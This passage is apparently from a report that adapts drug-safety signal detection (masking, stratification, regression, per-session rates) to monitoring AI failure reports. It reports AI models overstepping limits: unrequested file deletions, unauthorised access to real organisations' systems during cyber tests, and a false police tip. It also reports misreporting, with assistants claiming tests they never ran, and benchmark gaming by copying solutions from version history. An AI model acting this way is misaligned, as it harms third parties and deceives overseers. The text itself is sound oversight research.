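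For AI logs, it makes sense to run a parallel analysis routinely and reserve more detailed removals for pairs that reviewers are already examining. The developer would need to repeat its tests as the data change. EMA recommends periodic reassessment because the number of reports and the mix of products affect how well screening works. Both can change sharply when a developer releases a new model.

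## Comparing similar systems and counting per use

An analyst can also address masking by changing the comparison, without deleting any reports. They can compare a system only with similar systems or only within one group of users, or they can use a regression that estimates the effects of all systems at once. Both methods still depend on reports alone, and a narrower comparison can make masking worse. An analyst with usage data can instead calculate a system's failures per session, which doesn't depend on reports of other problems.

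### Splitting the reports into groups

Subgroup analysis calculates a separate ratio for each group of reports, such as those about men and those about women. Stratification splits the reports in the same way but then combines the groups. The expected count becomes the sum of the groups' own expected counts, where k is the group and N is its total number of reports:

$$E = \sum_k \frac{n_k^{\text{drug}} \times n_k^{\text{reaction}}}{N_k}$$

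Fusaroli and colleagues show why this can matter with finasteride, a drug that mostly men take. VigiBase has 59 reports of breast cancer with finasteride against 47 expected, which is not a signal. But the comparison group includes many women, who get breast cancer far more often. Among men there are 47 reports against one expected, and among women seven against two. Adding the two groups gives 54 against three. The comparison group's background rate is too high, which has an effect similar to masking, although no single product is responsible.

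Combining the groups can also hide a problem that affects only one of them. The antibiotic ceftriaxone, whose label now lists hepatitis, has 297 reports of the condition against 350 expected, so it looks slightly safer than average. But there are 58 reports against 34 expected among patients aged 75 to 86, and 31 against 13 among patients over 86.

A developer could reduce masking by comparing models within a subgroup of accounts. In the earlier example, the many jailbreak flags gave a masking factor of 5 for the new model's other failures. Suppose nearly all of those flags came from consumer accounts, and jailbreaks made up only 10% of the new model's flags from business accounts and 8% of the older models'. The masking factor for business accounts would then be 0.92/0.90, or 1.02. The developer wouldn't have to decide which flags to delete, but would miss failures that occur only in consumer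 use.

Some groupings introduce new errors. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug known to harm the heart, has 359 reports of heart failure against 152 expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues kept only serious reports, there were 261 against 291 expected, and the signal disappeared. People who take pembrolizumab are frail, so even their milder reactions often count as serious, and the restriction removes fewer of these than it does for other drugs. Heart failure then makes up a larger share of the other drugs' remaining reports, which raises the expected count. The same could happen if a developer analysed only the flags that staff had escalated, and staff escalated almost everything about a new model.

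### Grouping by number of reports

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking*, grouped reports by frequency instead of by type of patient. They reasoned that heavily reported drugs and reactions distort the expected counts of rarer ones, so it would be better to compare drug-reaction pairs with similar numbers of reports.

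They used 1,081,898 Chinese records from 2010 and 2011, covering 1,763 drugs, 877 reactions and 37,193 drug-reaction pairs. They sorted the drugs into three clusters by number of reports, using k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values. They then used it to divide each cluster by how common the reactions were, and again by how common the pairs were. This produced 21 clusters, and they calculated the information component (IC) separately in each. They checked the results against 12,493 pairs in which the drug's label already listed the reaction.

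| | Whole database | Within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 6,853 | 10,336 |
| Signals already on drug labels | 3,739 | 5,046 |
| Share of labelled pairs found | 29.9% | 40.4% |
| Share of signals that were on labels | 54.6% | 48.8% |

Clustering found more known reactions, but labelled reactions made up only 38% of the net increase in signals. Ordinary screening had missed 1,656 of the 5,046 labelled pairs that clustering flagged, so clustering must have missed 349 that ordinary screening had found. Wei and colleagues recommend using the method alongside ordinary screening.

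Some of the changes are too large to be convincing as unmasking. The antibiotic levofloxacin has 111,335 reports, 66 of which mention a fast heartbeat. The lower limit of the IC for this pair rose from −2.37 to 2.53, which means the underlying ratio rose about 30-fold. The last step of the clustering puts a drug's common and rare reactions in different clusters, so levofloxacin's total is much smaller in the clusters that contain its rare reactions. This would probably raise the ratio for almost any rare reaction to a popular drug, whether or not the drug causes it. Wei and colleagues also count every labelled pair without a signal as masked, though some may lack a signal because they have few reports.

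For AI logs, it makes more sense to group sessions by task or type of user, since these affect what can go wrong. The number of flags depends partly on which failures the developer is trying to detect.

### Fitting all systems at once

A two-by-two table examines one system and puts all the others together. Regression keeps them separate. Courtois, Pariente and colleagues (2018), in *Propensity Score-Based Approaches in High Dimension for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection*, describe the usual model, which treats each report as one observation. For AI, let p be the probability that a report mentions a particular failure mode, and let each X be 1 if the report names that system and 0 if it doesn't:

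$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2 + \dots + \beta_mX_m$$

The constant β₀ gives the background, and each of the other coefficients shows how much naming a system raises or lowers the odds of the failure. In the earlier example of unauthorised action, where system B masked system A, the ordinary reporting odds ratio for A is 1.52. A regression with a coefficient each for A and B attributes B's 300 reports of unauthorised action to B, so they don't raise the background. A's odds ratio rises to 6.37, almost the same as the PRR of 6.34 after removing B.

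The regression can do this for several masking systems at once, which would help with a class such as the statins. It also uses reports that name two systems. If A's failures occur mostly in reports that also name B, the regression will tend to attribute them to B, provided enough other reports name only one of the two. But the basic regression has no term for a failure that happens only when A and B work together, so an analyst would have to add one.

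A database with thousands of drugs needs thousands of coefficients, many of which depend on only a few reports. Shrinkage regression pulls these uncertain estimates towards zero. The version that Courtois and colleagues describe, called the lasso, subtracts a penalty from the measure of how well the model fits:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|$$

A larger λ sets more coefficients to exactly zero, leaving fewer possible signals. No value is obviously best, and the one that predicts reports most accurately isn't necessarily the best for finding signals.

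Caster, Norén and colleagues (2010), in *Large‐scale regression‐based pattern discovery*, were the first to use shrinkage regression to screen a large database, the World Health Organization's drug reports. The method removed some false positives and false negatives caused by other drugs. It detected some established safety problems earlier than the usual ratios did and others later, and reviewers can't easily see how the model arrived at a coefficient. Caster and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside the usual ratios.

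Courtois and colleagues tested several methods on 382,484 French reports, using drugs known to cause severe liver injury and drugs with no such link. The table compares an analysis of one drug at a time with one version of the lasso.

| | One drug at a time | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| All signals | 359 | 173 |
| Harmful drugs found, out of 114 | 86 | 64 |
| Harmless drugs flagged, out of 90 | 19 | 2 |

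The lasso gave far fewer false alarms but missed 22 more harmful drugs. Part of the difference comes from the threshold each method uses to flag a signal, and when Courtois and colleagues compared equal numbers of top-ranked signals, the lasso did better. Liver injury is a poor test of masking, though, because no one drug is likely to dominate its reports as statins dominated those of rhabdomyolysis. It appears in 22,440 of the French reports, and 922 drugs each had more than three such reports.

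The regression also doesn't remove masking by another failure mode. If 90% of A's reports are about hallucination, they still count as reports without unauthorised action, which lowers the odds of unauthorised action among A's reports. In the earlier example of 12 unauthorised actions among A's 20,000 reports, the regression would give an odds ratio of about 1.2, as the table did. A developer with that problem would need to split the reports into groups or use session counts.

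### Comparing only similar systems

Comparing a drug with others for the same illness, which researchers call an active comparator design, makes sense because the patients are more alike. This restriction prevents masking by the dominant product if that product is outside the smaller group, but if it is inside, it makes up a larger part of the comparison than before.

Fusaroli and colleagues found both advantages and disadvantages in restricting the comparison to similar patients when they studied tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia. The drug had 70 reports of anaemia, against 23 expected. Because leukaemia itself causes anaemia, they repeated the analysis using only reports that gave leukaemia as the reason for treatment.

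| Reports included | Anaemia reports | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 23 |
| Leukaemia given as the reason for treatment | 33 | 36 |
| Leukaemia not given as the reason | 37 | 14 |

The signal disappears among the leukaemia reports. This could be because the illness caused the anaemia, or because the comparison group hides a real effect. Three other drugs associated with anaemia make up a third of that group and raise the expected count: ibrutinib (13%), imatinib (10%) and venetoclax (10%). The reports that don't mention leukaemia avoid this problem, but many reports give no reason for treatment, so some of these patients probably had leukaemia too. None of the three comparisons settles whether the therapy causes anaemia.

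The distortion was much larger for two diabetes drugs. In 2007, concerns about rosiglitazone's effects on the heart led to a surge of reports. Bai, Douros and Gravel (2024), in *Masking in Active Comparator Designs in Pharmacovigilance*, used FDA reports from 1999 to 2013 to measure how this surge affected results for pioglitazone, a closely related drug. The table shows how much the PRR for pioglitazone rose when they removed the rosiglitazone reports.

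| Reaction and period | Compared with all drugs | Compared with similar drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, before the concerns | 0% | 10% |
| Heart attack, after | 41% | 1,800% |
| Heart failure, before | 1% | 62% |
| Heart failure, after | 4% | 103% |

A rise of 1,800% is a masking ratio of 19. The formula (1 − w)/(1 − s) then implies that rosiglitazone supplied about 95% or more of the heart attack reports in the restricted comparison group. In the full database, the masking ratio of 1.41 implies a share of roughly 30%. An analyst who chose the restricted group because it looked more careful would therefore have been far more likely to miss a signal for pioglitazone.

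Reports on coding agents could have the same problem. Suppose a database of 100,000 reports includes 10,000 on coding agents, and agent B is notorious for deleting files without being asked.

| | Unrequested deletion | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Agent B | 300 | 6,000 | 5.0% |
| Other coding agents | 15 | 3,000 | 0.5% |
| All other AI systems | 90 | 90,000 | 0.1% |

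The PRR for A depends heavily on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | With B | Without B | Masking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other systems | 4.9 | 17.7 | 3.6 |
| Other coding agents only | 0.57 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

A looks safer than average when compared only with coding agents, even though its share of deletions is four times that of the ordinary agents. Comparing A with everything does give a signal, but partly because most chatbots can't delete files at all, which is also why the 17.7 exaggerates the problem. The most informative figure is 4.0, which compares A with ordinary agents that do similar work. Its 95% interval starts at about 2.1, so it would pass the usual tests.

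After narrowing a comparison, the developer should check which systems are in the new group and how many reports of the failure involve each one. Fusaroli and colleagues recommend a similar check for drugs.

A second, wider comparison can also help. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, Qin and Chen (2026) compared drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder only with each other and found 100 signals that passed all four of their tests. None were for methylphenidate, which accounted for 51.3% of their 15,301 cases. It still had none when they compared it with all children's reports, which suggests that the narrow comparison group hadn't hidden any.

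The other drugs had 480 signals instead of 100 when methylphenidate was the only comparator. Any masking this removed must have come from the other comparison drugs, not from methylphenidate as Qin and Chen infer, because methylphenidate was the only one kept. For example, clonidine and guanfacine work in similar ways, so reports of low blood pressure with one could raise the expected count for the other.

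### Counting failures per session

All these methods use other reports to work out what is normal, but a developer that knows how many sessions a system has run can calculate its failure rate directly. Suppose the coding assistant from the start of the discussion of masking, with 12 deletion reports, ran 600,000 sessions while the other systems ran 24 million. The table includes the same 1,000 added reports as before, with no change in use.

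| The 1,000 new reports describe | PRR | Assistant's deletions per million sessions | Assistant's rate divided by everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no new reports) | 3.0 | 20 | 5.0 |
| another system deleting files | 0.29 | 20 | 0.44 |
| the same assistant hallucinating | 0.86 | 20 | 5.0 |
| another system hallucinating | 3.3 | 20 | 5.0 |

The assistant's rate stays at 20 per million because neither the 12 deletions nor the 600,000 sessions depend on what else people report. But masking returns if the developer divides that rate by the combined rate of all other systems. When another system deletes 1,000 files, the combined rate rises and the assistant looks safer than average again.

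To avoid this, the developer can compare the assistant with each of the other systems separately, or with its own earlier versions. If earlier versions deleted files in four sessions per million, we would expect 2.4 deletions in 600,000 sessions. At that rate, the chance of seeing 12 or more would be less than one in 100,000, however many hallucinations users reported.

This works only if the log can record more than one failure per session. If it records only the most prominent one, a session with a jailbreak and a deletion might count only as a jailbreak. A large increase in jailbreaks would then reduce the number of recorded deletions as well as their share.

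Outsiders can seldom make this calculation because, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the public rarely knows how many people use a particular system or how many conversations they have with it. Taking the failures from one source and the usage from another can also add errors, as Fusaroli and colleagues warn about drug data. For example, dividing news reports about all of a company's products by the number of people who use its chatbot wouldn't give a failure rate for the chatbot or for the products as a whole.

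### Estimating exposure from public data

Mengesha and colleagues try to distinguish AI that is more dangerous from AI that is more widely used. The analyst first defines the people or conversations at risk, the harmful event and the period, then estimates the number of harmful events and the exposure, which they define as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They prefer direct measurements, then combinations of partial sources, then expert estimates. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate.

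The main case study concerns conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counted as a harmful event if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
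| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "Mitigating", meaning that use is rising while harm per use falls. The number of harmful conversations still grew by 1.6 million. Incident counts alone would have given a different impression, because matching entries rose from two to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from eight to 77 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD results, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

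The estimates of harm and exposure are less independent than they appear in the table. The team estimated exposure from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then estimated harm by multiplying the resulting number of conversations by the share of undesired responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's published figures. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

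The number of users therefore largely cancels out of the harm per conversation, and affects the yearly average only through how many conversations fell in each month. The improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures for its own models. Mengesha and colleagues apply these figures to other companies' chatbots too. The figures concern "challenging" conversations, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million may be too high.

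They also ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of about two and the exposure estimates by about 1.5. It gave a 58.6% chance that the trend is "Mitigating", 31.6% that it is too unclear to classify and 9.8% that both use and harm per use are rising. These percentages are rough, partly because the simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent.

Abraham and colleagues apply three corrections to the AI Incident Database. They adjust for reporting delay by estimating how many incidents have happened but haven't yet appeared in the database. For example, if 60% of a month's incidents are usually on record by now, six recorded incidents suggest a total of ten. They then divide the estimated total by a measure of exposure. Where publicity seems important, they also use Google search interest to estimate how much of a rise is due to attention.

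The AI Incident Database can be checked against better data for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it to just 0.20. The two sources agreed on whether the problem was rare, growing or established in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

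Some of that disagreement may be due to incidents outside California, but most of the collisions probably never made the news, and a correction for delay can't recover them. The raw incident count was flat, while the rate per mile driven fell, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

No official count exists of deepfake incidents or uses. The team estimated use from the number of stars on eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. After adjusting for this estimate and for Google searches, they found that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when they changed several of their assumptions.

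The result is still weak evidence about deepfake risk. A star shows that somebody liked or bookmarked a tool, not how often people used it. More deepfakes could also cause more Google searches, so the adjustment might remove part of a real increase. Abraham and colleagues describe the result as a pattern in reporting and say that experts in the technology should interpret it.

Neither method would reveal an unfamiliar failure by itself. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that theirs "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms", because an analyst has to define the harm before counting it.

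### What usage counts can't correct

Even exact session counts don't make two rates comparable if people use the systems differently. Suppose an assistant makes one unrequested deletion per million ordinary chats and 50 per million longer tasks where it can edit files. If those tasks grow from 10% to 40% of its sessions, the overall rate rises from 5.9 to 20.6 per million without any change in its behaviour. A developer should calculate separate rates for different tasks, or count only the sessions where the assistant had permission to delete files.

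The failure count also includes only failures that were detected. If a new classifier catches 80% of deletions and the old one caught 40%, the recorded rate doubles even if the actual rate hasn't changed. Switching to a classifier that catches fewer deletions could hide a real increase. To compare periods, the developer could run the same classifier on old and new sessions, if it still has the old sessions.

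Deliberate misuse is harder to express as a rate because attackers don't say what they are doing, and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using the population that criminals might target as the denominator, because they didn't know how many people criminals had tried to defraud. A company can count the jailbreaks it detects per session, but attackers who learn to avoid detection will lower that rate.

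Even a large number of sessions may be too few to estimate the rate of a very rare failure. If an assistant runs 600,000 sessions without an unrequested deletion, its true rate could still be as high as five per million sessions, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 100 million sessions a year, that rate would mean 500 deletions a year.

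## New behaviour that existing labels and reviewers miss

A developer can count a failure only after somebody has noticed and labelled it. New behaviour can be missed before then, often because of familiar problems. A reviewer may file it under an existing label, or never reach it because there are so many other flags. Detectors may also miss it, because engineers built them for failures they already knew about. Removing reports and recalculating can't help in these cases, because the new behaviour has no count of its own.

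### Filing new behaviour under an old label

Drug safety databases use a standard dictionary that groups specific diagnoses under broader headings. Fusaroli and colleagues show how much the choice of heading matters for the psoriasis drug efalizumab and peripheral nerve damage.

| Label | Reports | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| All peripheral nerve damage | 23 | 16 |
| "Neuropathy peripheral", a general term | 1 | 9 |
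| Demyelinating polyneuropathy (loss of the nerves' insulating sheath) | 10 | 2 |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (the immune system attacks the nerves) | 3 | 0.1 |

Both specific diagnoses give a signal, but the broad group doesn't. The general term, for unspecified nerve damage, accounts for nine of the group's 16 expected reports but only one of its 23 actual reports. Many other drugs have reports under this term, which raise the group's expected count and make efalizumab's unusual cases look ordinary.

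For any broad label, the ratio of observed to expected reports is a weighted average. If q is the new problem's share of the label's expected count, then

$$R_{\text{label}} = q\,R_{\text{new}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{rest}}$$

The two specific diagnoses make up about 13% of the expected reports of nerve damage, and their combined ratio of actual to expected reports is about 6.2. If no report used both terms, the other kinds of nerve damage have ten reports against about 14 expected, a ratio of 0.72. The average across all nerve damage is 1.44, from 23 reports against 16 expected.

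An AI failure can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose a coding assistant starts telling users that it has run tests it never ran. Reviewers file these reports under hallucination, which is defensible because the statements are false. The expected count is 200 hallucination reports, including two about invented test results. The actual count is 218, including 20 about invented test results.

If invented test results had their own label, it would have 20 reports against two expected, a ratio of 10. When they are counted under hallucination, that label has 218 reports against 200 expected, a ratio of 1.09, and the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.95. Invented test results make up only 1% of the hallucination label's expected count, so reports of them would have to reach 101 times the expected number before the label's ratio reached 2.

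If another system dominated the hallucination reports, unmasking might double the label's ratio. The pair would then pass the threshold, but the reviewer would see a signal for hallucination, a known problem, and would probably set it aside.

Some new behaviour ends up in the "other" category. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based classification designed before transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) would now put most incidents there. Revising the categories solves this but makes it harder to compare counts from before and after the change.

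Very narrow labels cause the opposite problem, because they split related reports into small groups. Fusaroli and colleagues found three reports of "respiratory tract infection" with the leukaemia therapy tisagenlecleucel against two expected, which is not a signal. Doctors had mostly reported more specific illnesses, such as pneumonia (57 reports) and sinusitis (28). Respiratory infections as a group had 109 reports against 83 expected, and all infections together had 659 against 304.

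Analysts can therefore screen at several levels at once, if they allow for the extra false alarms. This would have worked for efalizumab because the dictionary already contained both specific diagnoses, but a new kind of AI behaviour may have no specific label to check.

A label can also describe what a product is for. Hereditary angioedema, a disease that causes swelling, appears in 1,707 reports with lanadelumab, against 0.6 expected, because the drug treats it. An AI agent that tests computer security could likewise collect thousands of flags for hacking while doing its job, and if it then broke into a real company's system, that flag would look the same as the others.

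### How much reviewers can read

Even a correctly labelled flag does no good if nobody reads it. If reviewers read a fraction f of the flags at random, and a new pattern occurs m times, the chance that they read at least one example is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^m$$

The table shows the results over 30 days for a team that can read 200 flags a day.

| The pattern occurs | Out of 10,000 flags a day (2% read) | Out of 50,000 flags a day (0.4% read) |
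|---|---|---|
| five times a day | 95% | 45% |
| once a day | 45% | 11% |
| once a week | 8% | 2% |

The second column shows what happens if familiar flags increase fivefold and the team stays the same size. The effect is the same whether the increase affects one system or all of them equally, so even an increase that cancels out in the PRR can keep reviewers from seeing a new problem. The team would have to read half of all flags to have a 95% chance of reading an example of the weekly pattern within a month.

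One example may not be enough for anyone to notice a pattern. A team that reads 2% of the flags has a 58% chance of reading at least three examples of the most frequent pattern in a month. If ten people share the work and don't compare notes, the chance that at least one of them reads three or more is below 4%.

Reviewers rarely have to choose flags at random, though. They could group similar flags and read ten from each of the 20 largest groups. This is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but a pattern with five flags a day out of 10,000 would almost certainly not be in one of those groups, so reviewers would never see it.

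Sampling by novelty puts the unusual flags first. Suppose software marks the 1,000 flags each day that are least similar to those reviewers have already read, and the team reads 200 of these at random. If examples of the new pattern are always among the 1,000, each has a 20% chance of being read. The team would have a 62% chance of finding the weekly pattern within a month, instead of 8%, and a chance of over 95% of finding the most frequent one within three days.

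Much of what reviewers read this way would be harmless, such as a request in a language new to the product. The method also fails if the software doesn't recognise the pattern as unusual. For example, a false statement about running tests may look much like any other false statement. It would be sensible for reviewers to keep reading some flags at random, so they can find what the software misses.

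### Detectors built for known failures

AI models can read far more than human reviewers can, but someone still has to decide what the models should look for. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

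Anthropic had found the earlier incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did and what it received in response. The transcripts came from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that it included a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

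The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The first scan passed on 1.9% of the transcripts, close to the 2% in the example above. Selecting transcripts by a rule is a much better way to find internet access than choosing them at random, but transcripts without signs of it never reach the second stage. This was a thorough search for a recurrence of a known problem, and it wasn't designed to find out what else the models might be doing.

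Anthropic has also built a classifier for this kind of failure. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

On 18 July 2026, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test on real websites. A check for escapes or unexpected internet access would probably have missed this, because the model was expected to use the internet and had nothing to escape from. Anthropic had given it a list of forbidden actions, including making purchases and creating accounts, but the list didn't rule out submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*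 (2026).

The tip went to spam and never reached the investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they hadn't known about the tip until the company contacted them, and then found it in the website's records.

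Sending the false tip to spam made sense for the police, since it kept detectives from wasting time on it. But it also left an AI model's false statement to the police among ordinary junk, where nobody had a reason to look for it. The police haven't explained why the tip went to spam, and there is no evidence that a large number of other alerts delayed its discovery at Anthropic. The case is an example of a mislabelled report and a failure nobody had anticipated, not of statistical masking.

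Anthropic reported the false tip along with other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes their real-world impact as minimal. The report sorts the behaviour into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The false tip doesn't fit that description well because no restriction was blocking the model. If persistence had been the only label, reviewers would have had to apply it too loosely or leave the tip out.

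A language model told to look for anything suspicious can miss new kinds of misbehaviour. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a case in which some agents taking a programming test called SWE-bench copied the official solutions from the project's version history, its record of past code changes. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model described it as "a routine investigation step". It identified the cheating only after they gave it a report describing the problem.

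This is one example, and developers have released stronger models since. But programmers routinely read version history, so one instance on its own gives a judge little reason to flag it. The action becomes suspicious when one model does it far more often than the others.

### Comparing groups of actions without preset labels

Zhong and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, built a tool in April 2026 that makes this comparison. Hodoscope doesn't decide whether an action is misbehaviour. It shows a human reviewer which kinds of action are unusually common in one group, where the groups might be different models taking the same test or one model doing different tasks. It works in five steps:

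1. It splits each transcript into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out file names and other details, so that the same action looks alike in different projects.
3. A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
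4. An algorithm called t-SNE uses these numbers to place every action on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
5. The tool calculates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map and colours the areas where one group is denser than the others.

A reviewer can click on any point in a coloured area to read the original action.

A group much larger than the others can dominate the layout of the map. Hodoscope therefore repeats actions from the smaller groups until every group is as large as the largest, moving the copies slightly so that they aren't identical. In one comparison of about 7,000 actions with 26,000, each action in the smaller group would appear three or four times. The copies give the smaller group equal influence on the map but add no new evidence.

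For group g and point p on the map, the density difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where K is the number of groups and f̂ is a group's estimated density at that point. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group doesn't get a higher value simply by having more actions. Suppose three models have densities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03 at some point. The difference for the first model is 0.08 − (0.01 + 0.03)/2 = 0.06, so that area would stand out on its map.

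Both kinds of masking can still occur with this formula. If the second model's density were 0.15 instead of 0.01, the average of the other two would be 0.09 and the first model's difference would fall to −0.01. The area would stand out for the second model, so a reviewer who looked at every group would still find the behaviour, but might miss that the first model shows it too.

If the first model instead got stuck repeating some harmless action until that action made up 90% of its record, its density everywhere else would fall to about a tenth of what it was. The 0.08 would become 0.008, and the difference would be −0.012. A developer should therefore merge repeated actions before drawing the map, as it would merge repeated flags.

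Hodoscope's main discovery came from Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that the organisers have removed from software projects. A model called MiniMax-M2.5 looked through the projects' version history unusually often. It was finding the original code there and copying it. Zhong and colleagues told the organisers, who removed the history and tested the models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after |
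|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight successes to three, while each of the others lost two, which could partly be due to chance. MiniMax-M2.5 also took almost four times as long once it had to write the code itself, which supports the explanation.

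Only MiniMax-M2.5 stood out on the map, even though four other models apparently benefited from the same flaw. Finding the behaviour in one model was enough to fix the test for all of them.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much reviewing Hodoscope saves. It can suggest an order for reading a group's actions, starting where the group differs most from the others and then moving to actions unlike those already on the list. The table shows the average position of the first confirmed misbehaviour. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The SWE-bench column concerns copying from version history.

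| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without the summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Reviewers would read 6 to 23 times fewer actions before reaching the first example than they would in random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, the misbehaviour was clustered densely enough that the tool found it almost as quickly by looking at one group alone.

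These figures probably overstate the savings in ordinary use. The researchers used a pattern-matching rule to decide which actions counted as misbehaviour, which amounts to assuming that a reviewer would recognise the first example immediately. They also knew which group to examine. In the case studies, they did the reviewing themselves, taking less than ten minutes and reading no more than 12 actions each time.

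The misbehaviour was also fairly common, making up 1.1% of actions in the ImpossibleBench group. That is about 20 times the share of a pattern that occurs five times in 10,000 flags. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour found in only one or a few transcripts may not form a visible cluster, so the false tip in Philadelphia could have been one point among thousands.

Behaviour that is equally common in every group doesn't stand out either. If five products share a model and all mislead users equally often, the density difference is about zero everywhere, just as the PRR stays close to 1. A developer could compare the products with an older model that doesn't have the fault, or compare different tasks, as Zhong and colleagues did with GPT-5's work on impossible and ordinary tasks. But to choose a useful comparison, the developer needs some idea of where the behaviour might be absent.

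Once reviewers have found something new, they can tell an automatic judge to look for it. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from Hodoscope to the instructions of four language models judging ImpossibleBench transcripts. They measured how likely each judge was to rate a cheating transcript as more suspicious than an honest one.

| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
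| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 97% | 93% |

The examples helped the weaker judges but made the strongest one worse. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts, the strongest judge's detection rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led it to focus on those tricks instead of reasoning more broadly. If that is right, teaching a judge about known failures can make it less likely to notice others. A developer could run one judge with the examples and another without them, and have people read the transcripts where the two disagree.

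### When one transcript is enough

A few good reports can reveal a problem that no ratio detects. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to light, against 37 expected. Fusaroli and colleagues found no signal in any patient group they considered, and no particular reaction that seemed to be masking one. Yet the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains VigiBase, had identified photosensitivity as a signal in 2009 from 16 reports.

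Those reports came from eight countries, so they were unlikely to reflect one doctor's habits or one local news story. In 15 of them, montelukast was the only suspected drug. Four patients recovered after they stopped taking it, and the reaction returned in two of them when they started again. Disproportionality analysis gives a report with these details the same weight as one that only names a drug and a symptom.

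Stopping and restarting a drug is a small experiment on one patient. An AI developer can do something similar by rerunning the model with and without the suspected cause, such as a particular instruction or tool. If the behaviour appears in four of 20 reruns with the tool and in none without it, the tool is a likely cause, though the true rate with the tool could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Failing to reproduce the behaviour is weaker evidence, because something that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of not appearing in 20.

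One transcript can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how often it occurs. The record has to be complete enough to show that the action took place and that nobody asked for it. For example, if a model writes that it would like to deceive its developer, it may be playing a role that a user gave it several messages earlier.

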